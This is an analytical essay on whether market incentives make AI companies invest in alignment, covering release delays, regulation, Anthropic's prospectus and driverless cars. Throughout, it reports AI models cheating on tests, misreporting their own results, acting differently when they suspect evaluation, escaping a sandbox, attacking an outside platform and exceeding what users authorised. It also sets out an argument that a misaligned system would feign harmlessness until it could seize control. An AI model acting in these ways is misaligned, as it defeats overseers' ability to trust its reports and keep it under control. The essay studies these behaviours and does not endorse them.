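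Anthropic also held Mythos Preview back for 24 hours of alignment tests before giving it to staff as a coding agent. The tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring the model's later use inside the company, before any customer could have complained.

Later models did much better on some of the faults Greenblatt described. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a marketing agency's reading of Anthropic's results, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI reported a different kind of improvement in its September model, GPT-6 Astra, which responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to requests for help with harmful tasks, such as planning a violent attack. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model",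 so OpenAI evidently thinks alignment helps to sell it.

Progress on cheating and honesty has been uneven. When METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. In September, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 more willing than its other recent models to assert low-harm falsehoods when instructed to.

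Cheating rates also differ greatly between companies. In December the safety firm Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that give an agent a chance to cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Flash is one of Google's cheaper models, and its buyers may use it mostly for simple work. Still, if customers punished cheating severely, Google would probably have lowered that rate. How often a model cheats seems to depend a great deal on what its developer chooses to work on.

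The result that best fits Mowshowitz's prediction comes from a few days of tentative tests reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the remaining cases at first looked like errors by the automatic graders because the model's explanations were so convincing, but it had misreported the numbers in its own code. Fable 5.2 took the obvious shortcuts much less often than Opus 5.5 but seemed to lie and overstate its results about as much. The tests can't show whether Anthropic's training caused this pattern. Good results are also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In one scenario, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions mentioned a benchmark.

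Cases like these show that companies can reduce a fault once people notice it, and that closer inspection often turns up more. They can't show how many faults remain hidden, because they include only faults that someone found. If recorded cheating fell to zero, the model might have stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

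Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in its November model remains low, and none of the evidence above shows that current models are close to causing a catastrophe. But Anthropic said in September that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance, so companies may have to spend more on the problem just to keep it from getting worse.

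### Are profitable systems less frightening?

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and AI, has argued that the market will push companies away from the most dangerous kinds of system. He sees a very large correlation between being commercially viable and not being scary. He says systems that nobody can understand or steer make poor products, and even a 1% chance of severe failure would deter many businesses. If something replaces today's language models, he therefore expects it to be about as scary or less so. He accepts that a dangerous design could win if it were capable enough, but thinks this unlikely.

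Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave three reasons to doubt this, any one of which would be enough. A really dangerous system would be clever enough to act harmless, as people planning a coup obey orders until they are ready. Even an openly misaligned system could make money for an owner who controlled its rewards, until it became powerful enough to seize them. People also build impressive things without a profit motive, such as Google DeepMind's MuZero, which taught itself board games without being given the rules. Byrnes thinks people enjoy doing science and showing off the results.

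The point about MuZero depends on how much dangerous systems will cost. Byrnes expects superintelligence to need new ideas more than enormous amounts of hardware, and he says the point matters less to people who disagree. If building superintelligence takes tens of billions of dollars, investors will strongly influence what gets built, and Gooen's correlation will matter more.

Gooen replied that making products highly reliable already solves much of the alignment problem, since reliable systems can do a lot of valuable work at low risk. Another reply countered that if a group is plotting against you, you are safer if its members have dementia, and you can find out whether they do long before the coup begins. Reliability is good news in a system that couldn't carry out a plot, but it would make a plot by a more capable system more likely to succeed.

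## What companies did when safety was costly

Fixing a fault that annoys customers usually pays for itself, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if safety cost it money. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays or lost sales, citing safety. They may have feared losing customers or facing action by courts and governments. Their staff may have pushed them, or their leaders may have believed the danger was real. Few of these decisions would count as commercial under Greenblatt's narrow definition.

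### OpenAI slows down

In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment meant to contain it. OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and there was early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

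The new safety monitoring added 20% to the computing OpenAI needed for development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is a direct example of an alignment tax. OpenAI hadn't said when its largest training run would resume, and it later said the pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

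Lost sales are an unlikely explanation, because the agents had attacked outsiders, not paying customers. Government pressure is more likely. TechSpot noted that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Staff were also restless. By September, some employees had resigned, former researchers were issuing public warnings, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking to staff about a pause coordinated with rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

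The same article reports that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because so many people were using Astra. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing training, because it can sell some of that power to customers instead. The high demand also suggests that news of the attacks had not put many buyers off.

OpenAI's next decision fits the commercial argument better. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people asked without checking with them. Customers have good reason to dislike both faults, and OpenAI acted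 on them before any customer had encountered them in this model.

OpenAI had been trying to balance those faults against persistence, which customers want. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful unless it goes beyond what its user has authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving the earlier model cost it about a month or two of sales. The successor hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's tests. If the extra time contributed to that result, it gave OpenAI a safer product that was also easier to sell.

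Aschenbrenner had forecast that companies would struggle to release models they couldn't show to be safe. In this case the company itself blocked the release, though it had reason to consider how the government would react. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Stan (2026) had reported in June, in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, that the administration wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. OpenAI now says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders can't tell how strict those requirements would be if the government had shown no interest.

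### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that his main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

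Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rough calculation suggests he is right about the cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $780 million in sales. (The lost profit would be smaller, since Anthropic also has to pay to run the model.) To justify losing $780 million, the delay would have to remove about a 1 in 500 chance of losing the $400 billion in Baker's example. Baker put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, so on those numbers a company that cared only about its own losses would not have waited.

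However, part of the delay makes ordinary business sense. Even a company with no interest in alignment would want to prevent theft of the weights, because anyone who steals them gets the product.

Anthropic's delay may have given the public much less time than the company gave up. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay would still have some value if the model turned out better aligned.

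Leaders' beliefs probably influenced this decision more than customers did. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic's founders largely control the company through a special class of shares, so investors cannot easily overrule them. The company also had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Leaders with the same beliefs might have trained the model on schedule if their company had little cash and nervous shareholders.

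Amodei thinks that choices like these also put pressure on rivals, through what he calls "market-like forces". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in that practice. This commercial incentive works through hiring, and it could reach safety work that customers never see. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might name a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The incentive also depends on recruits being able to tell which practices matter.

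Governments can push companies to loosen their safeguards. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is still fighting the label in court. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company expects the dispute to make some customers delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute was about how people use AI, not about alignment, but other companies will have noticed that refusing a government's demands can lose them business.

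### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. In June the company suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). After reading the share prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A month later it did so for six weeks, although it had not promised to.

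OpenAI has had a similar escape clause since April 2025. It says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. Both positions are reasonable for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful. But they let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards, which is the same problem that arises in economic models of a race between companies.

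People at OpenAI and Anthropic say openly that the market is not enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) makes OpenAI's commercial argument for safety, calling strong safeguards part of the infrastructure that widespread adoption requires. But Lehane also asks Congress for mandatory national rules because AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure is one reason developers keep working on a technology they think could cause human extinction (City AM, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs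 IPO push*).

These people have interests of their own. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Large companies may also gain from regulation because they can often bear its cost more easily than small ones, though this suspicion is less persuasive in Lehane's case because he asks that the rules apply only to the handful of leading developers.

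### Models that no customer uses

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

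If commercial incentives keep a dangerous model off the market, nobody outside the company can complain about it or switch to a rival. The company can still profit from using the model to write code and design its successor. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A model unfit to sell could therefore still be very valuable to its owner.

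Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its prospectus warns that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work". OpenAI has introduced a compulsory alignment test before it deploys a model widely among its own staff. A bad result loses the company no sales, so these safeguards depend on what managers fear and believe.

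So far, much of the protection against catastrophic harm has come from the models' limited capabilities. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence that the market has made AI safe. Companies are also working to remove the limitations that have kept the risk low.

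### The comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars are a much easier case for the market. A crash is visible, the victim is identifiable and can sue, and passengers can choose another taxi. Waymo, the leading company, has a good record. Its own analysis, which Fortune reported in November, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and finds 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

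Regulators still play a large part. On 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. California acted before there was a victim who could sue. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The pause went further than the state had required, perhaps because Waymo wanted to protect its reputation.

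In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The robotaxi struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

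Cruise also admitted to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash that left out the dragging. Even with a badly injured victim and cameras on the car, officials had to work to find out what had happened. An AI company would have far more opportunity to keep quiet if its model misbehaved on the company's own servers. And no one could calculate a safety record like Waymo's for a catastrophe that has never happened.

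### What investors and buyers respond to

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. In it, the company says that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor measure of danger, though, since Mills also counts 50,400 words of risk factors for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

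Anthropic warns that if its models develop too quickly for its safety measures, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" that damage its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to tell shareholders what they could lose, so this one covers the costs to the company at length and the externality only briefly. Anthropic adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which is close to admitting that the judgment-proof problem applies to the company.

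Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, to make the company sound as normal as possible. This would make sense if its advisers expected investors to dislike such spending. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

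Selfish investors also have little reason to pay less for a company's shares because of extinction risk, since they would die whether or not they owned the shares. But they could survive a smaller disaster and lose their investment. Share prices might therefore discourage a company from risking an expensive scandal while having almost no effect on whether it risks extinction.

Buyers respond quickly to some things that affect them directly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. He blames unpopular versions of Claude Opus, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps the data of customers who use Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Traders in prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on the news. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers could measure whether a serious alignment failure moves the price as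 much, though they would have to separate investors' fear of losing customers from their fear of new regulation.
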